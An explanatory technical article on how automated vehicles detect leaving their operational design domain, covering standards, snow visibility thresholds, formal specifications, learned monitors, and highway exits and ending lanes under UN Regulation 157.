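# Detecting when an automated vehicle leaves its operational design domain: highway exits, ending lanes and the onset of snow

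## What an operational design domain is, and why some of its edges are hard to detect

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the makers of a driving system intend it to work, such as the type of road, the weather, the speed or the state of the lane markings. Most engineers take the definition from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard J3016. It defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a system, or a single feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or roadway characteristics that must be present or absent. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) shares this text in a technically equivalent document, ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms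 related to driving automation systems* (2021).

ISO also maintains a vocabulary of transport terms. Its entry for *operational design domain* gives the example of a feature that drives the car only on fully access-controlled freeways (roads that vehicles enter and leave by ramps), in low-speed traffic and fair weather, where the road has good lane markings and no construction. A commuter could switch it on in a morning traffic jam and read until traffic speeds up, the exit approaches or it starts to snow.

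Each of those events is an ODD exit, the moment when one of the conditions of the ODD stops holding. If the ODD consists of conditions c₁ to cₙ, the vehicle is inside the ODD only while all of them hold.

Weather and lane markings can change quickly, and under the standard a transient change is not necessarily an ODD exit, because the system itself determines when the change calls for a fallback. Suppose a highway feature requires clearly visible lane lines and meets a short faded stretch. It can continue by using its map, its other sensors or the path of the vehicle ahead. If the lines stay obscured for longer, it asks the driver to take over. This is sensible engineering, but it makes an exit harder to define. If an exit were whatever the system declared to be one, no system could ever miss one. To define a missed exit, where the vehicle is outside its ODD and the system has not registered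 it, or a false exit, where the system reports an exit that has not happened, engineers need a real-world condition that is true or false regardless of what the system reports.

Robotaxis have recently reached such limits in service. Heavy rain flooded streets across the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November 2026. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one Waymo robotaxi blocking a flooded intersection and another disabled on a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard. The water reached some of the cars before Waymo halted the service for the day. Five days later, Waymo stopped the service again at 4 a.m. because of a storm forecast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). That decision covered the whole region at once, so the cars did not have to detect the conditions themselves.

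Regulators can also limit where an automated vehicle operates. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites, and Waymo then withdrew its cars from freeways in every state.

### Who has to detect the exit

Who must detect that a vehicle is leaving its operational design domain (ODD) depends on the level of automation. SAE's scale runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation) and applies to the feature in use, so one car can offer features at several levels. At level 2 the system steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises, and the driver must notice when the road or the weather no longer suits the feature. From level 3 upwards the system does the whole driving task, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS). A level 3 ADS must itself detect that it is about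 to leave its ODD and ask the human to take over (a transition demand) early enough for someone who was not watching the road to respond. A level 4 ADS cannot rely on a human to take over. It may invite a passenger to drive on when the motorway ends, but if the passenger is asleep it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a stop in a safe place. A level 5 ADS has no ODD limits to detect.

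The ODD monitor in an automated driving system detects when the vehicle has left its operational design domain (ODD). It compares the ODD with the current operational domain, which is the set of conditions the vehicle is in now, as reported by its sensors and data sources. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) considers automated trucks running between fixed hubs, with an ODD that includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall. Its safety argument makes separate claims that the system correctly determines each attribute, such as the road type or the snowfall, that it correctly concludes from those values that the vehicle has left the ODD, and that this conclusion leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre.

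The division is useful because an error in the first step carries over into the second undetected. A monitor that classifies heavy snow as light rain can apply its rule correctly and still leave the truck driving in conditions it cannot handle. The same work treats ODD exits as inevitable on open roads, however hard designers try to prevent them.

### Why a geofence is easy

A geofence is a limit given as map coordinates, such as the edge of a service area. Engineers store it as a polygon, a list of corner points, and use a point-in-polygon test to check whether the vehicle is inside. A common version draws a ray due east from the vehicle's position (x, y) and counts how many polygon edges it crosses. The vehicle is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. The ray crosses the edge from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂) if exactly one end of the edge lies north of the vehicle and the crossing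 point, at x₁ + (y − y₁)(x₂ − x₁)/(y₂ − y₁), lies east of x. The calculation takes a small fraction of a second, even for a border with thousands of corners.

The computer can use the planned route to predict when the vehicle will reach the border of the permitted area. The border and the route are both stored as chains of points, so the computer can find where the route first crosses the border and add up the length of road to that point. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a border 6 kilometres ahead is 200 seconds away. If the route changes, the computer repeats the calculation.

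Position error hardly affects the detection of a geofence crossing. Where the road crosses the border at a right angle, an error of 5 metres shifts the detected crossing by about 5 metres, or a sixth of a second at 30 metres per second. If the road runs along the border, the same error could put the car on the wrong side for kilometres, but the people who drew the border can move it. Geofence crossings are easy to detect mostly because people can choose where the border goes, which they can't do with snow.

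### Three ways for an edge to be hard

Many limits are semantic boundaries, which depend on what a road or a condition is, and the vehicle has to recognise it. ISO's example of the freeway feature contains several. "Fully access-controlled" is fairly precise, but "low-speed traffic", "fair weather" and "good lane markings" are not, and an engineer would have to establish what each of them means before building a monitor.

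**Vagueness** is the lack of an agreed boundary. A blizzard is snowy weather and a few flurries are not, but two careful observers with perfect instruments could still disagree about an afternoon in between. Better sensors do not help with this, so somebody has to decide where the boundary lies. They usually do so by choosing a proxy, a measurable quantity such as visibility in metres that stands in for the vague condition.

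**Measurement error** occurs when the boundary is well defined but the vehicle cannot tell which side it is on. For example, a car is either in the rightmost through lane or in the exit lane beside it, but its sensors may identify the wrong one. Better sensors, better maps and more observations help with this kind of error.

**Lack of foresight** means that the car can detect a change only when it reaches it. For example, a car may enter a mountain tunnel in rain and come out in snow. Even sensors that work perfectly may give no warning, because nothing in the tunnel shows what the weather is like beyond it. The car needs a warning from another source, such as a forecast, a roadside station or a vehicle further ahead.

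The table sorts four boundaries by these difficulties. The ratings are judgements about the typical case.

| Boundary | Vagueness | Measurement error | Lack of foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| City limit | None: the line is on the map | Small: a few metres of position error | None: the route gives the distance |
| Highway exit | Slight: does the ramp still count as highway? | Considerable: the exit lane runs beside the through lane | Slight for the place of the exit; real for whether the car will take it |
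| Lane that ends | Slight: where along the taper does it end? | Moderate: worn, covered or contradictory markings | Slight for a permanent layout, serious at roadworks |
| Onset of snow | Serious | Serious | Serious, unless outside data help |

A highway exit is a fairly clear boundary once the ODD specifies whether it includes the ramp. The condition "on a highway" looks semantic, but mapmakers have already classified the roads, and the map shows every ramp long before the car gets there. The truck example above includes slip roads, which puts the boundary at the far end of the ramp and gives the truck several hundred metres more to act.

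The remaining difficulties at a highway exit are locating the car precisely and knowing whether it will leave. Satellite positioning alone may not separate two adjacent lanes, so the monitor can place the car on the main carriageway when it is already exiting, or the reverse. The map shows where the exit is, but not whether this car will take it. The planned route provides that information if a destination has been entered. Otherwise, a highway feature may follow its lane, and if that lane becomes exit-only, the car leaves the highway without anyone having decided that it should.

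An ending lane counts as an ODD exit only if the ODD requires a continuing lane, for instance because the feature cannot merge by itself. A permanent lane drop is on the map, but a closure that a road crew set up with cones this morning may not be. In that case, the first evidence is what the cameras and the lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) detect as the cones come into range.

Snow has all three difficulties, and they make each other worse. Without an agreed line, there is no correct answer against which to measure the sensors' error. Precipitation degrades the sensors that measure it, and its arrival depends on weather the car cannot see. Even a developer's public description of the edge can be loose. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) says that the system already handles "rain, fog, sandstorms, and freezing temperatures", while the company is still working towards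 "snowier, winter weather". The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that Waymo had launched in Denver in September and was still testing its vehicles in snow. A fleet operator can use a forecast to stop its cars in advance, as Waymo did in San Francisco, but this also stops cars on streets that stay passable. A privately owned car halfway over a mountain pass does not have that option.

Training a network on labelled pictures of snowy roads seems a natural way to recognise such a vague condition, but it moves the difficulty rather than removing it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often turn to learned models because they cannot fully specify the domain. It also notes that the limits of the ODD for the whole system do not always match the limits of the data on which a learned component depends. A camera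 network may perform poorly in low sun on wet asphalt, which the ODD permits, and well in light snow, which the ODD excludes. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) goes further and leaves out neural detectors of unfamiliar inputs, on the grounds that a learned detector needs its own training and assurance and, under a strict safety process, its own ODD. This regress is a drawback, but not a decisive objection to using learned detectors in cars, which have few other ways to recognise snow from a camera image.

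### The argument for monitoring while driving

Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020) argue in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* that good design cannot remove a vehicle's need to monitor its limits. Public traffic, they reason, is an open world in which almost anything can happen, and an ODD tries to turn it into a closed one by stating assumptions about the roads, weather and kinds of road user. These assumptions may be false, so the boundaries that rest on them are uncertain as well. Designers can reduce the risk by shrinking the ODD, but they cannot eliminate it, except perhaps with a vehicle so cautious that it is hardly useful for transport. Enlarging the ODD can make the number of possible scenarios explode, leaving gaps in specification and testing.

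They then test the claim on its hardest case, a vehicle with every sensor, computer, algorithm and actuator duplicated in a different design. Simple majority voting could cover the failure of any part, so the vehicle would have much less need for elaborate monitoring of its own health. It would still have to check whether it was inside its ODD, because redundancy doesn't help it handle a road or snowstorm it wasn't designed for.

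Uncertain boundaries make detection harder still. Nolte and colleagues argue that the system must assess how close it is to its limits and how likely it is to cross them, because a yes-or-no test of the present moment is too weak. This requires prediction, which needs at least a model of the vehicle's shape and dynamics and a continuously updated estimate of whether it can still respond properly to the objects and events around it.

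They express the consequence for decisions in the notation of a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice in steps. The vehicle is in a state s and picks an action a from a set A. It should take a only if the resulting state s′ lies in a safe operational domain. The surroundings rule out some actions, the vehicle's own condition rules out others, and the admissible set is what survives both restrictions:

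A_adm = A_env ∩ A_int

Their example of a restriction from the vehicle's own condition is a car with poor sensor coverage to the rear, which should not change lanes. The scheme fits the highway exit well, because there the vehicle leaves the ODD through its own action. Staying in an exit-only lane leads to a state outside the ODD, and a planner with that information can rule it out in time. The scheme fits snow badly, because the system cannot steer away from the weather and can only slow down, stop or hand over control.

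The paper makes a conceptual argument, illustrated with a traffic scene, but reports no measurements. It therefore supports the need for monitoring but does not show how well any monitor works. Later research has largely moved toward monitoring too. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes recent research as extending the ODD from a static description of where a system may operate to an input for monitoring and fallback on the road.

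Nolte and colleagues ask for the likelihood that the vehicle will cross its boundary. That likelihood is well defined for a highway exit, because the car will either leave the highway or stay on it. But "snowy" is a vague word, so the likelihood of crossing into "snowy weather" has no definite value until someone defines what counts as crossing.

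## Rewriting a vague condition so that it can be checked

An engineer building a monitor for "not in snowy weather" can define the limit in three ways. The first is to keep the word "snowy" and define it by examples, such as pictures that people have labelled as snowy or not snowy. The second is to choose a proxy with a threshold, such as visibility below one kilometre. The third is to set the limit on the system's own performance instead of the weather, for example by requiring the cameras to find the lane markings at least 60 metres ahead.

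The choice of definition matters because the same weather can be inside the operational design domain under one definition and outside it under another. Thin, dry flurries look like snow to most labellers, but they barely reduce visibility and leave the lane markings clear until snow covers the road.

### Limits by name

People understand a named condition such as "no snow", and a driver, passenger or police officer can apply it without an instrument. It also covers cases that nobody listed in advance, such as snow blown off a field under a blue sky.

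The drawback is that the people who label the data decide where the boundary lies. Suppose two people sort 1,000 pictures and disagree about 200 of them. On each of those 200, a detector's answer matches exactly one of the two labellers, so its average agreement with them cannot exceed 90 per cent, however good the network is. The developer can give the labellers written instructions, such as to count a scene as snowy if flakes show against a dark background. But such an instruction is a rule that the developer could have put in the ODD in the first place.

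Vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, may remove the need for a purpose-made set of labelled pictures. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses them to describe driving scenes with attributes from an international standard and some more detailed ones. However, the line between flurries and snow then depends on the model's training data, which a car maker can hardly inspect.

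Road types have the same problem. AVSC (2020), a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an American industry group, warns that road classes such as "arterial" and "collector" are subjective and that people apply them inconsistently. It advises developers to start from specific mapped routes instead. This turns a semantic boundary into a geofence, which suits a robotaxi fleet in one city better than a private car, whose owner may want to use the feature on any motorway in the country.

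ISO's *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) keeps the road classes but requires users to define each one, since local names differ. It lists motorways and slip roads as separate types. An ODD that permits only motorways therefore ends where the slip road begins, and a manufacturer that wants to include the slip road must add it.

### Limits by a measured quantity

When a number defines a condition's boundary, two teams can test it and get the same answer. For snow, the usual measure is visibility. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, sorts snowfall into three classes by how far a person can see through it. The British Standards Institution published this taxonomy as the specification PAS 1883. AVSC gives the same thresholds and credits them to the American Meteorological Society.

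National weather services do not all use these thresholds. Weather observers in the United States use half a mile and a quarter of a mile.

| Condition and scale | Light | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, by visibility (Khastgir; AVSC) | above 1 km | 0.5 to 1 km | below 0.5 km |
| Snow, by visibility (US weather observers) | above 0.8 km | 0.4 to 0.8 km | 0.4 km or less |
| Rain, by rate (Khastgir; AVSC) | below 2.5 mm/h | 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h | above 7.6 mm/h |

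When visibility is 900 metres, snow is moderate on the British scale but light on the American one. At 450 metres, it is heavy on the British scale but moderate on the American one. A car that takes its snow class from an American weather service and its ODD from PAS 1883 could fail to detect that it has left its ODD, even if both sources were correct.

The specification gives rain a rate in millimetres per hour, but not snow. Khastgir gives two reasons. Snowfall rates are hard to measure directly, and the harm may depend more on how quickly snow builds up on surfaces than on how much falls. The specification therefore offers what it calls qualitative guidance, which is "human-inferred visibility" when snow alone reduces the view. This condition is awkward to apply on a real road, where snow often comes with mist or spray.

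For fog and other suspended particles, Khastgir uses a quantity that an instrument can measure, the meteorological optical range. It is the length of air that reduces a standard beam of white light to 5 per cent of its original strength. If the air removes light at a constant rate σ per metre, the fraction left after x metres is e^(−σx). The optical range V is the distance at which this fraction equals 0.05, so

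V = −ln(0.05)/σ ≈ 3/σ

The snow classes differ in how much light reaches a sensor. At an optical range of 1 kilometre, about 74 per cent of the light from an object 100 metres away gets through. A lidar pulse has to travel there and back, so about 55 per cent of it survives. At an optical range of 500 metres, only about 30 per cent of the pulse survives the same trip. These percentages assume that the air weakens the laser as much as it weakens visible light, which may not be true. Khastgir warns that visibility applies directly only to sensors that work at visible wavelengths, and that the loss also depends on the size and composition of the particles.

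The main weakness of measured limits is that the measured quantity may not track what impairs the system. Wet snow can cover a camera housing while a person can still see for two kilometres. The same snowfall can melt on a warm road and settle on a cold one. A visibility threshold therefore permits some dangerous drives and forbids some harmless ones.

AVSC's best practice treats a label such as "moderate rain" as a proxy for how much the weather blocks the sensors, combined with other influences on the system. A car with this label in its ODD does not necessarily measure rainfall. The label gives people a rough idea of when the service will run, but AVSC cautions that such terms may not be suitable for judging afterwards how the car should have behaved. AVSC also requires developers to define the ODD in terms that the ADS can identify or infer. A company that follows both parts of this guidance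 may end up with a public definition in words and an internal one in sensor readings. If a car then drives on through what its passengers call heavy snow, nobody outside the company can tell whether it failed to detect that it had left its ODD.

A numeric limit can also be incomplete. Khastgir requires a rain limit to include the time and area over which the rain is averaged, because rain varies within seconds and tens of metres. A radar average over a square kilometre can be well below the rate at which rain is falling on the car.

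An example in the specification shows how easily an ODD description can lose precision. The ODD, for an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, permitted wind up to 15 metres per second, rain up to 10 mm/h, and falling snow in the light and moderate classes. A checklist for the trial permits snow on the ground in "small depths only" but does not define "small". The prose version of the same ODD permits snow on the ground and omits the depth limit.

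### Limits by the system's own performance

A performance limit replaces a vague condition such as "no snow" with a requirement based on why the condition matters. Snow matters to a highway feature because it hides lane markings, blocks sensors and lengthens braking distances. The ODD could require, for example, that the system detect lane markings at least 60 metres ahead, which is two seconds of travel at 30 metres per second. This limit applies whether snow, low sun or worn paint makes the markings hard to detect. It also accounts for differences between vehicles, whereas a visibility threshold is the same for a car with one camera and a car with six.

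AVSC grades road markings as good, fair or poor, depending on how well the sensors of the ADS can detect them. Paint that looks poor to a person may therefore be usable for a car. AVSC gives no numbers for these grades, arguing that the industry needs more experience first. It defines "good" as clearly visible under nominal conditions "as defined by the ADS's ODD", so an ODD that requires good markings relies on a grade that refers back to the ODD.

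The serious difficulty is that the system has to detect its own failure. On a snowy road, tyres leave two dark parallel tracks, and a camera network may classify them as lane markings. It would then report a long detection range with high confidence without having found any real marking. The check needs an independent reference, such as a map of the painted lines or a second type of sensor. Even with a good reference, the check covers only perception, and a car may locate every marking perfectly on a wet road that is about to freeze.

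A performance limit also gives little warning, because by the time detection range drops, performance is already degrading. A driver can check the chance of snow before crossing a mountain pass, but no forecast gives the distance at which a particular camera will detect the lane markings.

Like any ODD limit, this one must be either met or not met regardless of what the system reports. Engineers can therefore define it by the true range, as reference equipment would measure it in a test, and treat the car's own figure as an estimate of that range. The system misses an ODD exit when the true range is below 60 metres but its estimate is not.

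### What standards settle and what they leave to the maker

The standards provide a shared list of attributes but mostly don't set thresholds for them. ISO 34503 requires whoever specifies an ODD to provide an objective measurement for every attribute. If a system can handle only light rain, its maker should specify a rainfall rate below 2.5 mm/h.

The standard also requires a maker who permits a general attribute to make sure that everything beneath it in the list is within the ODD. Permitting "snowfall" without further detail therefore permits heavy snowfall.

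A boundary can also include a time limit. ISO gives the example of an ODD that allows up to two minutes of heavy rain. This helps with the transient changes that SAE's definition leaves to the system, because the maker sets the tolerance in advance. Two minutes is generous, though, since a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 3.6 kilometres in that time.

Limits can also depend on each other. In another of ISO's examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. If rain starts while the vehicle is doing 70, it is immediately outside its ODD, and it can get back inside by slowing down. At a gentle deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, this takes about four seconds. A maker could write a similar rule for light snow, so that the vehicle would sometimes only need to slow down when snow begins.

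ISO separates the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the conditions in the place where the maker wants to deploy the vehicle. Snow is part of Denver's target domain whether or not the cars there can drive in it. Where the target domain includes conditions outside the ODD, the vehicle will leave its ODD, and ISO calls for fallback manoeuvres when it does.

PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 both exclude monitoring requirements from their scope. Under both, however, the ADS or a dispatcher should compare current conditions with the ODD, and under ISO 34503 monitoring should also forecast an upcoming boundary early enough to act. Neither standard sets an acceptable rate of missed ODD exits or a maximum detection delay.

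The Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems (ASAM) is developing a machine-readable language called OpenODD. Its concept paper requires attributes that people can measure and verify. According to the paper, no list of attributes can cover everything, but each ODD must assign every attribute on the chosen list to the inside or the outside, with a binary, "non fuzzy" boundary. One of the future users it describes is an engineer who needs clear criteria for detecting at runtime that the vehicle is unintentionally leaving its ODD. A language can express such criteria, but someone still has to choose the threshold for snow.

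European law also leaves that choice to the manufacturer. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires the manufacturer to establish the conditions of the ODD and their measurable limits, including those for rain, snow and fog. The manufacturer cannot just declare "no bad weather", but two manufacturers may declare different limits for the same condition.

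*Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, a University of Waterloo thesis, argues that existing work does not quantify the ODD directly and lacks a general monitoring strategy for systems that rely on machine learning.

### Turning the definition into a check

Once every condition has a quantity and a threshold, monitoring becomes a matter of logic. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, sets this out step by step. The world consists of attributes A₁ to Aₙ, such as road type or speed, and each has a set of possible values. The operational domain is the set of all combinations of those values. A statement compares one attribute with one value, and a specification joins statements with "and" and "not". His example describes a system for motorways without pedestrians, at speeds up to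 60 km/h:

S₁: road type = motorway
S₂: pedestrian present = false
S₃: speed < 60 km/h
Specification = S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ S₃

The ODD is the set of all combinations that make the specification true. The current operational domain (COD) is the combination that holds at the vehicle's present time and place, so

COD ∈ ODD ⇔ the specification is true of the COD

An ODD monitor repeatedly evaluates the right-hand side. If the car is on a motorway at 50 km/h and a pedestrian appears, S₂ becomes false, which makes the whole specification false.

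In Shakeri's example, the sentence allows speeds "up to" 60 km/h, but the formula requires a speed below 60. A car at exactly 60 km/h is therefore inside the ODD according to the sentence and outside it according to the formula. The difference hardly matters here, but the same inconsistency in a snow rule could decide whether a whole class of weather is inside or outside the ODD.

Under Shakeri's permissive assumption, the system permits every value of an attribute that the specification does not mention. A rule that covers falling snow but not snow on the road then allows the car to drive on a snow-covered road as soon as the snow stops falling. OpenODD's requirement to assign every attribute would expose this gap if the chosen list includes snow on the road.

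The formalisation makes the logic exact but does not improve the measurements. Shakeri defines the COD in terms of what the vehicle's sensors measure, and he admits that measurement techniques "remain largely unstandardized" and that future methods will have to deal with measurement error. Even describing an object's position on the road requires deciding whether to treat the object as a point or give it a radius. He also leaves time limits, such as ISO's two minutes of heavy rain, to future work. The paper therefore clearly defines a correct monitor but gives no evidence of how close a real one could come to meeting that definition.

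### Finding the limit from data

Developers can also look for the boundary by observing where the system works. Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, define the ODD as the conditions under which using a machine-learning component does not endanger the vehicle. This definition is based on performance, but a car cannot observe its own future safety. They therefore learn a monitor that uses only a sequence of signals available on board to predict whether the system is about to leave its ODD.

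Torfah and Seshia's method, which they evaluate on a driving case study, includes counterexample-guided refinement. In general, a learner proposes a monitor, a search looks for situations in which the monitor is wrong, and the learner uses those situations to improve it. This suits limits such as snow because the search concentrates on situations near the limit, where ordinary driving data may be scarce. The quality of the monitor is limited by the simulations or recordings that are searched, so if the simulated snow never sticks to a camera, the search will never find that failure.

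In *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features*, Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2024) continue to search, after the feature is on the road, for the conditions in which it meets its requirements. They describe operating conditions in terms that people can read and use fuzzy behaviour oracles to grade how well the feature meets its requirements. The results help engineers generate conditional ODD statements semi-automatically and revise the ODD when a machine-learning component changes. Such a statement might permit lane changes in light snow below a certain speed.

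A case study on a lane-change assistant reports a 55 per cent improvement in scalability, which allows the feature to run in a broader ODD. This figure describes how widely the feature can operate, not how often it detects that the vehicle has left its ODD. Widening the ODD could increase or reduce the number of missed ODD exits.

Learning a boundary from operating data also has a statistical limit. Suppose a feature completes 50 drives in light snow without a failure. If the drives are independent, a system that fails on almost 6 per cent of drives would still produce this result one time in twenty. To rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand with the same confidence, the developer needs about 3,000 drives without a failure. Operating data can therefore reveal conditions in which a system often fails fairly quickly, but it takes many more drives to show that a condition is safe enough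 to include.

### A snow rule in three clauses

"Not in snowy weather" covers at least three hazards. Falling snow reduces visibility, snow on the road hides markings and reduces grip, and snow on the sensors blocks them. These hazards come and go at different times, so a usable rule needs a clause for each. In the table below, the 1-kilometre figure comes from PAS 1883, and all the other numbers are illustrative.

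| Clause | Quantity | ODD exit when | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: falling snow | Optical range V while the precipitation is snow | V below 1 km, averaged over 1 minute | Cameras and lidar on the car; roadside weather stations |
| R: snow on the road | Share c of the lane surface that snow covers over the next 50 m | c above 20 per cent | Forward cameras; road-weather stations; reports from vehicles ahead |
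| S: snow on the sensors | Share b of a forward sensor's window that snow blocks | b above 10 per cent for 5 seconds, despite cleaning | The sensor's own blockage check; comparison with other sensors |

In Shakeri's notation, the vehicle is inside this part of its ODD while ¬F ∧ ¬R ∧ ¬S holds, so it leaves as soon as F, R or S becomes true.

In thin flurries, with an optical range of 3 kilometres, a dry road and clean sensors, all three clauses are false and the car may drive on. Many people would still call this snowy weather, so the maker has to explain to customers that the feature permits light snow. An hour after a heavier shower, the sky may be clear and the road white, so F is false but R is true, and the car is outside its ODD. A rule about weather alone would miss this exit. In wet snow just above freezing, slush may build up on the camera window while the road stays black and the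 optical range stays above 1 kilometre, so that only S is true.

Clause F replaces the human judgement in PAS 1883 with optical range, which an instrument can measure. It also counts any loss of visibility while snow is falling, because a car cannot easily tell snow from mist or spray. This produces some extra exits from the operational design domain in mixed weather, but it drops the specification's requirement that snow alone reduce the view.

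Clause R uses coverage because a camera can estimate it more easily than depth. The clause is weakest for ice. AVSC notes that packed snow can leave an icy surface and that both people and vision systems may be unable to see black ice. The maker should therefore add a separate limit for ice, based on road-surface temperature and moisture.

Clause S does not fit neatly into the taxonomies. PAS 1883 has an attribute for snowfall under weather and another for snow on the road under scenery, but none for snow on the vehicle. ISO 34503 covers conditions inside the vehicle in an annex on "operational design conditions". An engineer could reasonably treat a blocked sensor as a fault rather than an ODD exit. The car has to respond in either case, but if the company counts blocked sensors as faults, the figures for missed exits in its safety record will leave them out.

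The rule is still incomplete because "averaged over 1 minute" has two possible meanings. Suppose a car at 30 metres per second drives into a band of snow where the optical range drops at once from 5 kilometres to 500 metres. If the software averages the range itself, the average falls below 1 kilometre after about 53 seconds, or 1.6 kilometres into the snow. If it averages σ, the rate at which the air removes light, and converts the result back into a range, that range falls below 1 kilometre after about 27 seconds, or 800 metres into the snow. Both versions match the words in the table, so the specification has to define which quantity to average.

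The threshold also needs evidence, because the 1-kilometre figure comes from a scale for describing weather, not from tests of a particular car. The developer has to drive the system in snow with visibility above and below 1 kilometre, under supervision or on a test track, and record how well it detects markings and other vehicles. If its performance already drops at 1.4 kilometres, the developer has to raise the threshold.

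## Detecting the end of a highway, an exit or a lane

"On a highway" is easier to check than "not in snowy weather", because regulators have already defined it in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the rules for approving automated lane keeping systems. These are level 3 features that drive a car along a motorway without supervision. The driver can activate one only where the law bans pedestrians and cyclists and the road is designed with a physical separation between the two directions of traffic. If either condition stops holding, the system must immediately issue a transition demand.

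A car can often detect the separation between opposing traffic. Lidar easily detects a concrete barrier a few metres to the left. A wide median with trees is harder, because the opposite carriageway may be out of sight, and the road then looks like a one-way street. Roadworks can also put both directions on one carriageway with only cones between them. Because the regulation refers to the road's design, it is unclear whether such a stretch still qualifies, and a careful maker would exclude it explicitly.

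The regulation requires a ban on pedestrians and cyclists, which a car can observe only at a sign, usually at the entrance. The car therefore has to rely on a map or on a sign it passed some time ago. The road may have no ban even if the verge is empty, and a ban still applies when a stranded motorist walks along the shoulder. Shakeri's motorway example instead required that no pedestrian be present, which sensors can check continuously.

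The regulation's introduction describes roads whose separation also keeps traffic from cutting across the vehicle's path, but the binding clause leaves this out. A system built only to the binding clause could therefore treat a divided road with junctions as part of its ODD. A manufacturer can prevent this by excluding roads with junctions from the ODD it defines.

### A planned exit

Several points at an exit could count as the end of the highway. The table uses illustrative distances and a speed of 30 metres per second. The nose is the painted wedge where the ramp separates from the main carriageway.

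| Point | Position | Time from the nose | What changes there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit sign | 1,000 m before the nose | 33 s before | Nothing yet; the sign confirms the map |
| Start of the exit lane | 250 m before the nose | 8 s before | The car can begin to leave |
| Nose | 0 m | 0 s | The car can no longer return to the highway |
| End of the ramp | 350 m after the nose | 23 s after, braking evenly to a stop | Junction, cross traffic, perhaps pedestrians |

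Under the regulation's definition, the highway may continue to the end of the ramp, because pedestrians are usually banned there too and a one-way ramp has no opposing traffic to separate. But where an exit ramp runs beside an entry ramp with only paint between them, the physical separation ends much earlier.

The regulation avoids this problem by treating a highway exit as a planned event, so the handover has to come before the exit. It also allows a regular lane change only into a regular lane of travel or a hard shoulder that the authorities have temporarily opened to traffic. An exit lane is neither, so in normal driving an approved system cannot move into it and the driver has to. For such a car, the practical boundary is the start of the exit lane, 600 metres before the junction in the table.

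A car that misses its planned exit is still on the highway, so it would normally only need a detour. But once an approved system has issued a transition demand, it cannot cancel the demand and drive on, because it may end it only when the driver takes over or a minimal risk manoeuvre begins.

### A lane that becomes exit-only

If the car's lane becomes an exit lane, the car leaves the highway by staying in that lane. The ODD exit lies at the nose or further along the ramp, as before, but the car has to act while it can still change lanes.

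Whether a lane's end is an ODD exit depends on whether the system can merge. According to *ALKS*, by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the original version of the regulation covered driving at up to 60 km/h in one lane, while the later version allows up to 130 km/h and lane changes. The later version also allows a car to change lanes because it cannot continue in its current one. A car that can do this can move left and stay within its ODD. Otherwise, it has to hand over to the driver, which it can plan well in advance if it knows which lane it is in.

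Merging also depends on traffic. Under the regulation, the car may start a lane change only if the target lane has enough free space or is likely to have it shortly. The change must not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. In dense traffic a suitable gap may never appear, so the monitor needs a latest point for merging, after which it treats the lane as an ODD exit. A later supplement, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as adopted, also limits regular lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle.

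American roads usually mark an exit-only lane with a yellow panel on the overhead sign and a wide line of short dashes. A system that misses both may detect the exit only when its lane bends away. Following the vehicle ahead is dangerous in an exit-only lane because the other driver may intend to exit, though it is a reasonable way to cross a stretch of faded markings.

### A highway that becomes an ordinary road

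Some highways continue as roads with junctions. The car reaches the new road without changing lanes or turning, and it cannot avoid it by merging because every lane leads there. The ODD ends at the first point where one of its conditions fails. An end-of-motorway sign marks the legal change, but the median barrier may stop before the sign or continue for a kilometre beyond it.

An ordinary road can look much like a highway. *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, a 2020 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes US Highway 441 at Delray Beach, Florida, which has two lanes in each direction and an earthen median 25 feet wide. Within five miles, it also has 34 intersecting roads and driveways and 17 crossovers through the median.

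This road fails the UN definition because it has bicycle lanes on both sides. Without them, and with a ban on pedestrians and cyclists, it could arguably meet the binding clause, even though a road or driveway joins it every 240 metres on average.

At 69 miles per hour, the car in the NTSB's case would cover 240 metres in about eight seconds. Between driveways, images from a forward camera might show only straight lanes and a wide median, so a detector that classifies single images could label the road a highway most of the time. A detector that also keeps a record of what the car has passed would do better, because one driveway is strong evidence against a highway, even after it is out of view.

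### A lane that ends

When a lane ends, the highway continues and still meets both parts of the UN definition, so the vehicle leaves its ODD only if its system needs the lane to continue.

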